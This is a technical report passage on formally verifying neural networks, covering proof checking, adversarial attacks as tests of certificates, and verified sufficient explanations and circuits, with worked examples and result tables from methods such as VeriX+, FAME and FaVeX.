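$$1.5 - y_1 - y_2 \le 0,\qquad y_1 \le \frac{x+1}{2},\qquad y_2 \le \frac{1-x}{2}.$$

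Adding the three inequalities gives 1.5 ≤ 1, which is false, so no counterexample exists. The checker only has to confirm that each inequality follows from the network and the region, and then add them up, regardless of how the verifier found them. For a branch-and-bound proof, it does this for every case and also confirms that the cases cover the whole region.

The checker would catch a verifier that skipped a case or computed a wrong bound. It would have caught the average-pooling bug described in the previous section only if it had its own correct rule for average pooling.

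Proof size and checking time grow with the number of cases. If a verifier splits a problem into a million cases, it has to record a million such arguments, and the checker has to go through them all. Exact fractions avoid rounding errors in the checker but are slower to compute with than floating-point numbers. A verifier that works in single precision may also produce bounds that are slightly off and fail an exact check, even when the claim is true. The checked proof still covers only the stated region, and it applies to the real-number network unless its rules also model the deployed arithmetic.

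Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs for "proved" answers as a longer-term goal for the competition. Until then, a user can run a second verifier, preferably one that shares no code with the first. SuperSimple, for example, is a poor check on α,β-CROWN because both use auto_LiRPA.

### Attacking certified inputs

Attacks remain useful after verification because one valid counterexample inside a certified region refutes the certificate. This test takes little compute, even when the verifier took hours to run, and anyone can repeat it without access to the verifier's code.

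The attacker should run the deployed program on the same hardware and with the same batch size, so that the test includes its rounding errors. The size of any violation helps to identify the cause. A computed margin of −3 suggests a bug in the verifier, a mistake in the specification or a backdoor like those described above. A margin of −0.0000001 more likely comes from ordinary rounding, but it still means that the certificate does not hold for the deployed network.

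An attack can also expose a faulty verifier without changing the label. If a verifier reports that the margin never drops below 0.4, and an attack finds an image in the region with a margin of 0.3, the bound is wrong even though the network classifies the image correctly. ACT applies the same idea inside the network by running sample inputs and checking that the resulting values lie within the bounds it has computed. This can detect some errors long before anyone finds a counterexample.

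A failed attack is stronger evidence for a certificate when the attack was likely to find any error. Suppose a faulty verifier has certified 450 images, each with a 1% chance of being vulnerable. An attack that finds 90% of counterexamples has about a 98% chance of exposing the fault. If the counterexamples are hidden and the attack finds only 5% of them, the chance falls to 20%. Problems with known counterexamples are a better test because the tester doesn't have to search for the counterexamples. The CIFAR-100 set includes some of these, about 18% of its problems, to help identify unsound results.

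## Whether an attack can establish that an explanation is sufficient

A tester can check a robustness claim about one image with a single attack or proof. Explaining why the network classified that image as it did usually takes hundreds of checks, and each check depends on the results of earlier ones, so one wrong result can invalidate the whole explanation.

### What a sufficient explanation claims

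A sufficient explanation, which much of the literature calls an abductive explanation, is a set of input features that fixes the prediction. If those features keep their original values, the prediction stays the same however the others vary within the region. For the MNIST 7, the features are pixels. Write *S* for the set of fixed pixels, *c* for the class that the network predicts (right or wrong) and *m* for the margin of that class. Then *S* is sufficient if

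$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon \text{ and } x'_i=x_i \text{ for all } i\in S:\quad m(x')>0 .$$

The claim that an explanation is sufficient is a robustness claim with some pixels fixed. A verifier can check it in the usual way by giving each fixed pixel a range of zero width and letting the others vary.

Whether an explanation is sufficient depends heavily on the perturbation budget ε. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) computed explanations for an MNIST network at several budgets. The average explanation had 59 pixels at ε = 0.007 and 219 at ε = 0.012.

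Adding pixels to a sufficient explanation leaves it sufficient, because fixing more pixels only shrinks the region. The set of all pixels is always sufficient, but it doesn't show which pixels matter, so researchers look for small explanations. A sufficient explanation is minimal if removing any one pixel makes it insufficient, and minimum if no sufficient explanation has fewer pixels.

A network with three inputs shows the difference. Each input can be anything from 0 to 1, the original input is (0, 0, 0), and the margin is

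$$m(x) = 1 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2+x_3-2).$$

If *x*₁ stays at 0, the sum inside the ReLU never exceeds zero and the margin is always 1, so {*x*₁} is sufficient. The margin is also always 1 if *x*₂ and *x*₃ both stay at 0, so {*x*₂, *x*₃} is sufficient. Fixing *x*₂ alone is not enough, because the margin is −1 when *x*₁ and *x*₃ are both 1, and fixing *x*₃ alone fails in the same way. Both explanations are therefore minimal, but {*x*₁} is the smallest. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that finding the smallest explanation means searching among exponentially many minimal ones, so most methods stop at a minimal explanation.

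### The deletion algorithm

The standard method for finding a minimal explanation starts with every pixel fixed and tries to free them one at a time. At each step, a verifier checks whether a counterexample exists when that pixel and all those already freed can vary. The pixel stays free if the verifier proves that there is no counterexample, but if the verifier finds one, the pixel is fixed at its original value again and stays in the explanation. This takes one check per pixel, or 784 for an MNIST image.

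With a complete verifier that finishes every check, the resulting explanation is both sufficient and minimal. It is sufficient because the last successful check covered exactly the final set of free pixels. It is minimal because each pixel in the explanation has a counterexample that changes only that pixel and pixels the algorithm had already freed. Those pixels stay free, so the same counterexample would still apply if the algorithm freed that pixel at the end.

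The minimal explanation depends on the order in which the inputs are processed. In the three-input network, starting with *x*₁ gives {*x*₂, *x*₃}, and leaving *x*₁ until last gives {*x*₁}. On MNIST, Bassan and colleagues obtained explanations averaging 153 pixels when they started with the pixels that affect the output least, and 231 when they followed the pixels' positions in the image.

VeriX, a system from 2023, checks pixels one by one. Its successor, VeriX+, by Wu and colleagues, checks them in batches. A proof that covers half of the remaining pixels replaces hundreds of separate proofs. If the check fails, VeriX+ splits the batch and tries again. It also compares the predicted class with the most likely alternatives first. On a convolutional MNIST network, these two changes cut the average time from 439 to 46 seconds and left the explanations at about 106 pixels. VeriX+ also uses bounds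 on the network's output to choose a better pixel order, which shortened the explanations on a traffic-sign network from 569 pixels to 356.

When the verifier returns "unknown", VeriX+ keeps the pixel in the explanation. The explanation remains sufficient but may contain pixels it doesn't need, so a weak verifier makes explanations longer.

### Why a failed attack cannot free a feature

Suppose we run the same algorithm with an attack in place of the verifier. If the attack finds a counterexample, we cannot add the pixel to those already freed. If the attack finds nothing, the pixel may be safe to free, or the attack may have missed a counterexample.

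If the attack misses a counterexample and the algorithm frees the pixel, the final explanation will be insufficient, whatever the algorithm decides about the remaining pixels. The missed counterexample changes only pixels that are already free. It keeps the original values of all the others, so it stays in the permitted region whether the algorithm later fixes or frees them.

The risk of wrongly freeing a pixel grows quickly with the number of pixels that must be kept. Suppose an explanation has 50 such pixels and the attack misses 1% of counterexamples. If the misses are independent, the chance of wrongly freeing at least one pixel is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With 180 pixels, roughly the average for VeriX+ on one MNIST network, it is 84%. Keeping the risk for those 180 pixels below 5% would require an attack that misses no more than about one counterexample in 3,500. The misses may well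 cluster on particular images. Fewer explanations would then be insufficient, but those would probably lack many of the pixels they need.

An attack's miss rate on whole images probably also understates how often it will miss when checking explanations. The deletion algorithm frees pixels until the lowest margin in the region is close to zero, and each later check adds only one more pixel. Many of the counterexamples the attack has to find therefore have margins only slightly below zero. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD misses most often in this situation, when an image's smallest successful change is close to the budget.

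Later checks offer some protection, because each one searches a region that still contains the missed counterexample. But if the attack finds it during a later check, the newest pixel will seem necessary. The algorithm should restore that pixel's original value and run the network again. If the prediction is still wrong, an earlier check missed a counterexample. Without this test, the algorithm could keep every remaining pixel unnecessarily and produce an explanation that is both too long and insufficient.

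A user can also use attacks to search for an explanation and run a verifier once at the end. A proof for the final set of free pixels shows that the explanation is sufficient, regardless of how the algorithm chose them. However, this check is usually the hardest because it has the most free pixels. If the verifier returns "unknown", the user still doesn't know whether the explanation is sufficient.

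### Features that are harmless only on their own

It would be much faster to test every pixel separately, in parallel, and free all those that pass. This fails even with a perfect verifier. Take two inputs between 0 and 1, an original input of (0, 0) and the margin

$$m(x) = 1 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1).$$

If only *x*₁ or only *x*₂ varies, the sum inside the ReLU is at most zero and the margin is always 1. Testing each input separately would therefore free both, but at (1, 1) the margin is −1. The deletion algorithm avoids this mistake because it tests the second input with the first one already free.

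An attack that tests both inputs together can also miss the counterexample in this network. The gradient at (0, 0) is zero, so PGD has to start elsewhere to find it.

Tests that show a pixel is needed can run in parallel. Once some pixels are free, a counterexample that changes only those pixels and one other shows that this other pixel cannot be freed, whether or not the rest are freed. Boumazouza and colleagues prove that many features can be added to an explanation at once, but that separate checks cannot justify freeing several together.

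### Explanations and counterexamples as duals

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva showed in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2019) that explanations and counterexamples determine each other. They define an explanation as a smallest possible list of feature values that guarantees a prediction for every input that has them, not just inputs near one image. A counterexample is a similar list that rules the prediction out. They prove that every explanation conflicts with every counterexample on the value of at least one feature. Their running example is a set of rules that predicts whether a diner will wait for a table. One explanation for "will wait" is that the restaurant has some customers and the estimated wait is no more than an hour. One counterexample is an estimated wait of over an hour.

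For a single input, *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a version of this duality that applies directly to attacks. Each counterexample changes some set of features. An explanation is sufficient if and only if it fixes at least one feature from every such set, since otherwise it would still permit a counterexample. In the three-input network, the smallest sets of changes that produce a counterexample are {*x*₁, *x*₂} and {*x*₁, *x*₃}. Fixing *x*₁ blocks both, and so does fixing *x*₂ and *x*₃ together, so the two minimal explanations are the same as before.

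Suppose an attack finds only the counterexample that changes *x*₁ and *x*₂. Fixing *x*₂ blocks it, so we could wrongly conclude that {*x*₂} is a sufficient explanation. Fixing *x*₂ doesn't block the counterexample that the attack missed, which changes *x*₁ and *x*₃. To prove sufficiency this way, we would need to find every counterexample, or at least every minimal set of changes.

An incomplete list of counterexamples still gives a lower bound on the size of a sufficient explanation. If an attack finds ten counterexamples, no two of which change the same pixel, every sufficient explanation must contain at least ten pixels. If a verifier then proves that a 30-pixel explanation is sufficient, the smallest one has between 10 and 30 pixels.

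### FAME: bounds to free, attacks to keep

FAME, a method that Boumazouza and colleagues introduced in 2026, frees pixels only when a proven bound justifies it and uses attacks only to show that pixels are needed.

To free many pixels at once, it relies on linear relaxation. For each rival class *i* and each set *A* of free pixels, the relaxation gives a bound of the form

$$f_c(x') - f_i(x') \;\ge\; b_i - \sum_{j\in A} c_{ij},$$

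where *b*ᵢ is the bound's value at the original image and *c*ᵢⱼ is the most that changing pixel *j* can lower it. If the right-hand side is positive for every rival class, FAME can free all of *A* in one step. Unlike separate tests, this adds up the effects of all the free pixels.

Each rival class therefore has an allowance, *b*ᵢ, and each free pixel uses up part of it. In an example from Boumazouza and colleagues, two classes have allowances of 10 and 20. Pixel *p* would use 2 of the first and 8 of the second, pixel *q* would use 7 and 4, and pixel *r* would use 3 and 3. Freeing all three would use 12, which exceeds the first allowance. FAME's greedy rule calculates the share of each allowance that a pixel would use, and frees the pixel whose largest share is lowest. It frees *r* (30%) and then *p* (40%), and leaves *q* (70%) fixed. In a single round on four networks, this rule took about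 a tenth of the time of an exact solver, and its explanations were at most about nine pixels longer on average.

The bounds get looser as more pixels vary, so FAME starts with images in which only a limited number of pixels may change. After freeing a batch, it recomputes the bounds and looks for more. This made a large difference on a small residual network for CIFAR-10, with ε = 2/255. One round freed an average of 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, while repeated rounds freed 476 and took about 32 minutes per image. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on this network. (Boumazouza and colleagues report only 241 free pixels for the complete procedure. Its extra steps can only free more pixels, so the two averages probably cover different sets of images.)

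FAME then runs a one-step gradient attack on each pixel that is still fixed. A successful attack shows that the pixel has to stay fixed. Attacks are useful at this stage because a larger region makes counterexamples easier to find but bounds looser. Finally, VeriX+ uses the exact verifier Marabou to check the pixels that neither method has settled. The table compares this procedure with VeriX+ alone, at ε = 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for traffic signs.

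| Network | VeriX+ alone: pixels | VeriX+ alone: time | With FAME: pixels | With FAME: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 | 14 s | 224 | 14 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 | 57 s | 114 | 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56 s | 333 | 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185 s | 322 | 138 s |

FAME gave shorter explanations than VeriX+ on three of the four networks, and longer ones on the fully connected traffic-sign network. Its advantage on MNIST may depend on how Boumazouza and colleagues ran VeriX+. Wu and colleagues, who trained these networks, report VeriX+ explanations averaging 180 and 101 pixels at the same ε, which is shorter than FAME's. The reason for the difference isn't clear.

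The same experiments suggest how often it would be a mistake to free a pixel because an attack failed. On the fully connected MNIST network, the bounds left 225 pixels fixed on average, and the attack appears to have found no counterexample for about 44 of them. The exact check then freed fewer than one of the 44. The network has only 20 hidden ReLUs, so Marabou probably settled nearly every case. If so, the attack missed a counterexample for almost all of the 44.

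The main reason was that the bounds had already freed nearly every pixel that could safely vary, so almost all the pixels left for the attack were needed. The attack's miss rate mattered less, since it missed only about a fifth of the pixels that had to be kept. By the formula for surviving inputs given earlier, surviving an attack is weak evidence that an input has no counterexample when nearly every input tested has one, even if the attack misses few. A stronger attack than this one-step version would have settled more of the 44, but the ones it failed on would still have been mostly needed pixels.

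### How often sampled explanations are insufficient

Anchors and SIS (sufficient input subsets) are two well-known methods that look for sufficient explanations without proofs, by testing the network on sampled variations of the features outside the explanation. Bassan and colleagues ran both on 100 images from each of three datasets and checked the explanations with a verifier. They compared the two methods with two proof-based versions of the deletion algorithm, which by construction produce only sufficient explanations.

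| Method | MNIST: sufficient | MNIST: time | CIFAR-10: sufficient | CIFAR-10: time | Traffic signs: sufficient | Traffic signs: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 25% | 0.6 s | 3% | 1.2 s | 17% | 0.1 s |
| SIS | 22% | 323 s | 0% | 554 s | 6% | 95 s |
| Proofs on the full network | 100% | 208 s | 100% | 1,838 s | 100% | 23,504 s |
| Proofs on reduced networks | 100% | 122 s | 100% | 1,181 s | 100% | 10,235 s |

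At most a quarter of the sampled explanations were sufficient, even though the permitted changes were tiny (ε was 0.01 for MNIST and traffic signs, and 0.001 for CIFAR-10). The true shares could be higher if the verifier returned "unknown" for some explanations. Nobody should therefore read the output of Anchors or SIS as a guarantee of sufficiency. But these results don't mean that either method failed at its own task, because both aim only for a set of features that nearly determines the prediction.

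Anchors took about a second or less per image, while the faster proof-based method took nearly three hours on traffic signs. Sampling isn't always quicker, though. On MNIST, SIS took more than twice as long as the method that proved its explanations.

That method saves time by merging neurons that behave alike. It replaces the merged neurons with ranges wide enough to cover their behaviour in the original network, so an explanation that is sufficient for the reduced network is also sufficient for the original. The wider ranges may create counterexamples that don't hold for the original network, so the method runs every counterexample on the original. If the original network still gives the right prediction, the method splits some of the merged neurons again and repeats the check. It starts with 10% of the neurons and adds another 10% each time.

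Narodytska and colleagues proposed another check of Anchors in 2019 that measures how close an explanation comes to being sufficient. They wrote the model and the explanation as a logical formula and used a model counter, a program that estimates how many solutions a formula has. This gives the share of inputs matching the explanation that receive the same prediction. An explanation with a share of 99.9% would fail the test for sufficiency, but it could still be accurate enough for someone who only wants to know what usually determines the prediction.

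### The missing comparison with AutoAttack

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison between explanations computed with AutoAttack and verified explanations. The results for Anchors and SIS can't substitute for one, because a gradient attack would probably find many of the counterexamples that random samples miss.

The closest comparison is for importance scores, which rank pixels without claiming that any set of them is sufficient. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, present EVA, which scores a group of pixels by how much the lowest margin in the region rises when those pixels are fixed. EVA uses verified bounds for this. Attacks could also estimate the rise, but without a guarantee, and Fel and colleagues note that one earlier method ran over 50,000 attacks per explanation. *Sparks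 of Explainability* (2025) describes versions of EVA that replace the bounds with attacks or uniform random samples, and describes their lack of a guarantee as a disadvantage.

EVA's scores can still be inexact even though they use verified bounds, because EVA subtracts one lower bound on the margin from another. Both bounds are valid, but if one is looser than the other, the difference can be too high or too low. Subtracting the results of two attacks has the same problem, so even a thorough comparison of the two kinds of score would not show how often an attack produces an insufficient explanation.

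The missing experiment would be easy to run on small networks. A researcher could use AutoAttack in the deletion algorithm on the MNIST network with 20 ReLUs, then check each finished explanation with one exact proof. VeriX+ takes about 28 seconds to produce a whole explanation on that network, so a single check per image should be feasible for thousands of images. The share of insufficient explanations would show how much AutoAttack's misses accumulate. The result might not carry over to large networks, for the same reasons that AutoAttack's miss rate on small ones might not.

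### The case for explanations without proof

Most networks in use have no verified explanation to compare with. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) states that formal explanation does not scale to neural networks in practice. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) used robustness verifiers to raise the limit from a few tens of ReLUs to several hundred. The standard method can fail completely on larger networks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* reports that the method found no counterexamples in hours of computing per image on networks with about 230,000 ReLUs.

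Newer methods work on deeper networks by changing the form of the explanation. In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) produce a logical formula instead of a list of features. Every input that satisfies the formula provably gets the same prediction. To make the proof easier, they fix some internal neurons as active or inactive, matching their state for the original input, which limits the inputs the formula can cover. Unlike a list of fixed pixels, a formula can express relationships between features, such as a limit on the sum of two pixels. But the formulas are large and complex, and Kolárik and colleagues rely on additional tools to make them readable.

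If verification leaves many pixels unsettled, a proof-based algorithm that keeps them all may return most of the image. An attack-based explanation can be much shorter, and anyone can check part of the evidence for it. Each counterexample is a specific image that the network labels differently, found by allowing one more pixel to change. For someone debugging a network, these images may be more useful than a guarantee about the remaining pixels. If several of them change only the background, for example, the network is relying on something it should ignore.

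A tester can also support a weaker claim, called a probabilistic explanation, that the prediction stays the same for at least a chosen share of the inputs that match the fixed features. After choosing the features, the tester can use random samples to bound the share of exceptions, as for robustness claims. The samples have to be new, because an algorithm that used earlier samples to choose the features will have picked features for which those samples happened not to fail. Like other bounds of this kind, the result offers little protection against an adversary.

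Sufficiency hardly matters for some purposes. Wu and colleagues use a long explanation as a warning that the prediction may be wrong. On an MNIST network, explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for incorrect ones. A simple classifier that used explanation length and the network's confidence distinguished correct predictions from incorrect ones with 82% accuracy on MNIST and 73% on traffic signs. This use depends on the classifier's accuracy on new images, which a tester can measure directly. Lengths computed with attacks might work just as well, though Wu and colleagues tested only verified explanations.

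An unproved explanation does the most harm when someone relies on it as a guarantee. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that income and existing debt alone determined a refusal, and that no permitted change to the other details would have reversed it. One counterexample would disprove this, and the applicant has good reason to look for one. If the lender has only run an attack, it should say that AutoAttack found no change to the other details that reversed the decision, and state how large a change the attack was allowed to make.

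## Trivial explanations and what proofs reveal about them

A sufficient explanation is trivial if it is correct but gives almost no information. One example is the set of all pixels, which is always sufficient.

The empty set can also be a trivial explanation. For a correctly classified image, it is sufficient exactly when the network is robust on the whole region. This follows from the definition of sufficiency in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, which reduces to the robustness claim when no pixels are fixed. An empty explanation is therefore as strong as a robustness certificate, but it doesn't single out any pixel. For a robust image, every set of pixels is sufficient, and only the empty one is minimal.

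A proof can be just as uninformative. If a network has few enough possible inputs, a program can run it on all of them. This brute-force proof shows exactly how the network behaves but doesn't explain why.

Whether an explanation is trivial depends partly on the budget. The running example in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* is a classifier with three inputs that returns class 1 if *x*₁ is between 0 and 2 and 4*x*₁ is at least *x*₂ + *x*₃. The original input is (1, 1, 1), and the budget ε limits the total size of the three changes. Up to ε = 0.5, no permitted change alters the class, so the explanation is empty. Between 0.5 and 2, fixing *x*₁ is both necessary and sufficient to keep the class the same. Above 2, changing any one input can alter the class, so only the full set is sufficient. The explanation therefore distinguishes between the inputs only in the middle range.

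### Errors in opposite directions

In the deletion algorithm, missed counterexamples make the explanation smaller, and timeouts make it larger. The algorithm would return the full set if the verifier always timed out, and the empty set for every image if the attack never succeeded, which would imply that the network is robust everywhere.

Missed counterexamples do more harm than timeouts, because they make the explanation insufficient, while timeouts only make it longer. But people usually prefer short explanations, so a comparison that scores methods only by length can favour a weak attack because it misses counterexamples.

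Parity shows how a proof can expose a trivial explanation. The parity of *n* bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise, so flipping any single bit changes the output. Suppose the region allows every bit to vary. If a set leaves out any bit, that bit is free to change, and flipping it gives a counterexample, so only the full set of bits is sufficient.

For 20 bits, there are 1,048,575 smaller sets, but 20 counterexamples refute them all. Flipping only bit 7, for instance, refutes every set that leaves out bit 7. If an attack-based method returned a 12-bit explanation, we would know it was wrong, and flipping any one of the other eight bits would confirm it.

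A gradient attack that starts at the original input could make this mistake if the network rounds each input to 0 or 1 before computing the parity, because the rounding masks the gradients. Random starting points would solve the problem quickly, so parity is not hard for attacks in general.

For parity, the full set is the right answer because every bit matters. But a verifier that timed out on every check would produce the same set. To tell the two cases apart, a user needs to know which features have a counterexample and which only lack a proof.

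### FaVeX: separating needed features from unsettled ones

FaVeX, the method in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, sorts features into those it has proved irrelevant, those with a counterexample, and unknowns, for which the verifier reached no answer. The explanation consists of the features with counterexamples and the unknowns. If the verifier were complete and always finished, there would be no unknowns, and the result would be an ordinary minimal explanation.

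FaVeX also changes what happens when a check times out before settling whether a feature is irrelevant. The standard method fixes that feature at its original value for the rest of the run, whereas FaVeX lets it vary in later checks without counting it as irrelevant. Those checks therefore cover a larger region, where counterexamples are easier to find.

A small network for breast-cancer data, with nine input features and ε = 0.6, shows the difference. Both methods go through the features in order.

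| Feature | Standard method | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | proved irrelevant | proved irrelevant |
| 6 | counterexample | counterexample |
| 7 | timeout, then fixed | unknown, may still vary |
| 8 | proved irrelevant | counterexample |
| 9 | timeout, then fixed | counterexample |

The standard explanation contains features 6, 7 and 9, and only feature 6 has a counterexample. FaVeX returns features 6, 7, 8 and 9, and features 6, 8 and 9 have counterexamples.

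Feature 8 shows a drawback of this approach. The standard method proved that feature 8 can vary safely as long as feature 7 stays fixed. FaVeX found a counterexample because it let feature 7 vary too. Such a counterexample shows only that a feature can't safely vary together with all the unknowns, not that the explanation needs it. In this example, FaVeX's explanation would still be sufficient without feature 8.

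Consecutive checks often differ by only one feature, and FaVeX uses this in its search for counterexamples. It starts from the input in the previous search that came closest to changing the prediction. The features that could already vary keep their values from that input, and the attack changes only the newly added feature. FaVeX runs 128 of these searches in parallel, each with ten steps of PGD. Any counterexample they find lies in the full region, so it is genuine. If they all fail, FaVeX runs branch and bound before deciding whether to free the feature. A missed counterexample can therefore waste time or leave a feature's status unknown, but it can't make the explanation insufficient.

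On small networks, where both methods can compute standard explanations, this attack accounts for much of FaVeX's speed. For a CIFAR-10 network with 100 ReLUs, a batched search like VeriX+'s took 198 seconds per image. Reusing the case splits from earlier checks reduced this to 111 seconds, and adding the restricted attack reduced it to 25. FaVeX also stops testing batches once a check on a single feature fails, which reduced the time to 14 seconds. The average length of the explanations didn't change.

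The table shows results for two larger networks, one with about 25,000 ReLUs and one with about 230,000. Each check had a 60-second limit.

| Network and data | ε | Standard: features | Standard: time | FaVeX: with counterexample | FaVeX: unknown | FaVeX: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 ReLUs, MNIST | 0.25 | 248 | 45 min | 160 | 94 | 10 min |
| 25,000 ReLUs, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 461 | 150 min | 210 | 252 | 19 min |
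| 230,000 ReLUs, MNIST | 0.25 | 452 | 239 min | 207 | 249 | 74 min |
| 230,000 ReLUs, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 731 | 425 min | 467 | 266 | 109 min |

The standard method found no counterexamples on either the smaller or the larger networks, so every feature in its explanations was there because of a timeout. On the larger MNIST network, it kept 452 of 784 pixels without showing that any of them was needed. FaVeX's explanations are less than 3% longer, but between 45% and 64% of their features have a counterexample. In one MNIST image, the pixels with counterexamples indicate a recognisable change from one digit to another. The results are averages over ten images for the smaller network and only three for the larger one.

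The budgets are larger than those these networks were trained to withstand (0.2 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10). At a smaller budget, the correct explanation would be empty for every image on which the network is robust.

A better attack also reduced the number of unknowns. On the larger MNIST network, adding the restricted attack raised the number of pixels with a counterexample from 151 to 196 per image. The earlier searches had missed these additional counterexamples, so a method that freed pixels whenever those searches failed would have wrongly freed pixels.

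### Proofs that certify without explaining

Explanations of a network's internal workings can be trivial too. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithm that a network's weights implement. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding the algorithm reduces the computation needed to prove how accurate the network is.

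"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained to return the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so each model can be run on all of them. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but uses no information about how the model works internally.

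Gross and colleagues then studied the models' weights. Each model has one attention head, which assigns an attention weight to each of the four numbers and combines them. Increasing a number by one multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates, and the head copies it to the output.

This structure permits shorter proofs. Because the head computes a weighted average, Gross and colleagues could prove that a model is right on an input whenever it is right on certain simpler inputs. Each of these contains only the largest number, the last number and at most one other, so there are far fewer of them to check. The shortest proofs also use the rest of the explanation, for example by approximating the attention weights with a simple rule based on the size of each number.

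| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Check the simpler inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Same, with cruder bounds | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The last column counts the numbers we would still need to describe the model's behaviour after accepting the explanation. For the brute-force proof, this count is 2³⁰, because there are 64 output scores for each of the 64⁴ inputs. This proof gives the tightest guarantee and leaves the most unexplained. At the other extreme, a proof with no computation can guarantee that the accuracy is at least 0%.

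Checking the simpler inputs takes about four million times less computation than the brute-force proof and lowers the guarantee by less than five points. That is good evidence that the explanation captures something real about the model, because a false account of the weights wouldn't normally allow such a short proof with such a tight bound.

A low guarantee is much weaker evidence against an explanation, as the last two rows of the table show. Their proofs differ mainly in how they bound the sum of two parts of the model. Like interval bounds, the cruder proof adds the minimum of each part, even though the two minimums may never occur together. In the other proof, Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss by moving the average effect of a variable that affects both parts from one part to the other before bounding each. This raises the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% for the same model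 and explanation.

Among models compared under the same type of proof, the guarantee was usually higher when a model's weights matched the simplified rule more closely, but even in the clearest case the match accounted for only about 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

Small errors are a serious obstacle to short proofs. When Gross and colleagues separately approximated the matrices that determine the attention weights, each error was small. But a proof has to allow for the worst way the errors could combine, and the resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect that larger networks will often have this problem, because there may be no short reason why the errors don't accumulate.

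*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess mechanistic explanations produced by any method. Gross and colleagues tested only one-layer models on a toy task, and they limited inputs to four numbers because longer inputs would have made the brute-force comparison infeasible.

### Circuits with guarantees

In larger networks, researchers often look for a circuit, a subset of components that they believe produces a particular behaviour. To test a circuit, they set the other components to fixed values, such as zero, and check that the output barely changes. A circuit resembles a sufficient explanation, with neurons or filters in place of pixels. The whole network is always a valid but trivial circuit.

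Most tests of circuits use a sample of inputs, but Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that the circuit's scores stay within a tolerance δ of the full network's for every input in a region. They feed the same input to the network and to a copy reduced to the circuit, and use α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between the outputs. A greedy algorithm removes one component at a time as long as the proof succeeds. The table compares this method with the same algorithm using sampled inputs. Components are neurons for MNIST and filters for the other datasets.

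| Dataset | Sampling: components | Sampling: circuits robust | Proofs: components | Proofs: time per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

All the circuits found with proofs are robust by construction. Sampling took less than a second per circuit, but it produced a robust circuit less than half the time. It also produced smaller circuits than the proof-based search on every dataset, by about 0.7 to 3.3 components on average. We would expect this error from a search that misses counterexamples. Obtaining a guarantee therefore required only a few more components.

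The values assigned to the removed components also matter. Hadad and colleagues took circuits found by setting removed components to zero or to average values, and tested whether they still matched the network when those components took other values they could reach in the region. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits passed.

Minimality is harder to guarantee for circuits than for sets of pixels, because adding a component can break a valid circuit. Hadad and colleagues show this with a toy circuit that computes the parity of its components' outputs. The circuit should return *x*₂, and three of its components output *x*₂, *x*₁ and *x*₁. Together, these three give the right answer because the two copies of *x*₁ cancel. Removing any one breaks the circuit, so a greedy algorithm stops with all three. But removing both copies of *x*₁ leaves only the component that outputs *x*₂, which is correct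 alone.

This can't happen if enlarging a valid circuit always leaves it valid. Hadad and colleagues prove that this holds when the guarantee covers changes to both the input and the removed components, provided that the components can jointly take any combination of the values each can take separately. The greedy algorithm then finds a circuit from which nothing more can be removed without making it invalid, though a smaller valid circuit may exist elsewhere in the network.

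### Graph networks whose explanations do not explain

Some networks produce an explanation with every prediction. A self-explaining graph network, for example, classifies graphs such as molecules, where atoms are nodes and bonds are edges. Its extractor selects part of the graph, which serves as the explanation, and its classifier then makes the prediction from that part alone.

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under idealised conditions, the usual training objectives favour the smallest subgraph that gets the same label on its own as the whole graph. The paper calls this a "Trivial Explanation", but this report uses the term differently, because such a subgraph need not be sufficient. Suppose one classifier outputs yes if a graph has any edge, and another outputs yes if every node has a neighbour. Both output yes for a triangle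 and for a single edge by itself, so they share the same Trivial Explanation. For the second classifier, however, one edge of the triangle isn't sufficient, because removing the other two leaves the third node without a neighbour and changes the output. A sufficient explanation for this classifier needs two edges, so it distinguishes the two classifiers, unlike the Trivial Explanation. For labels that depend only on whether some pattern is present, the smallest subgraph is also sufficient.

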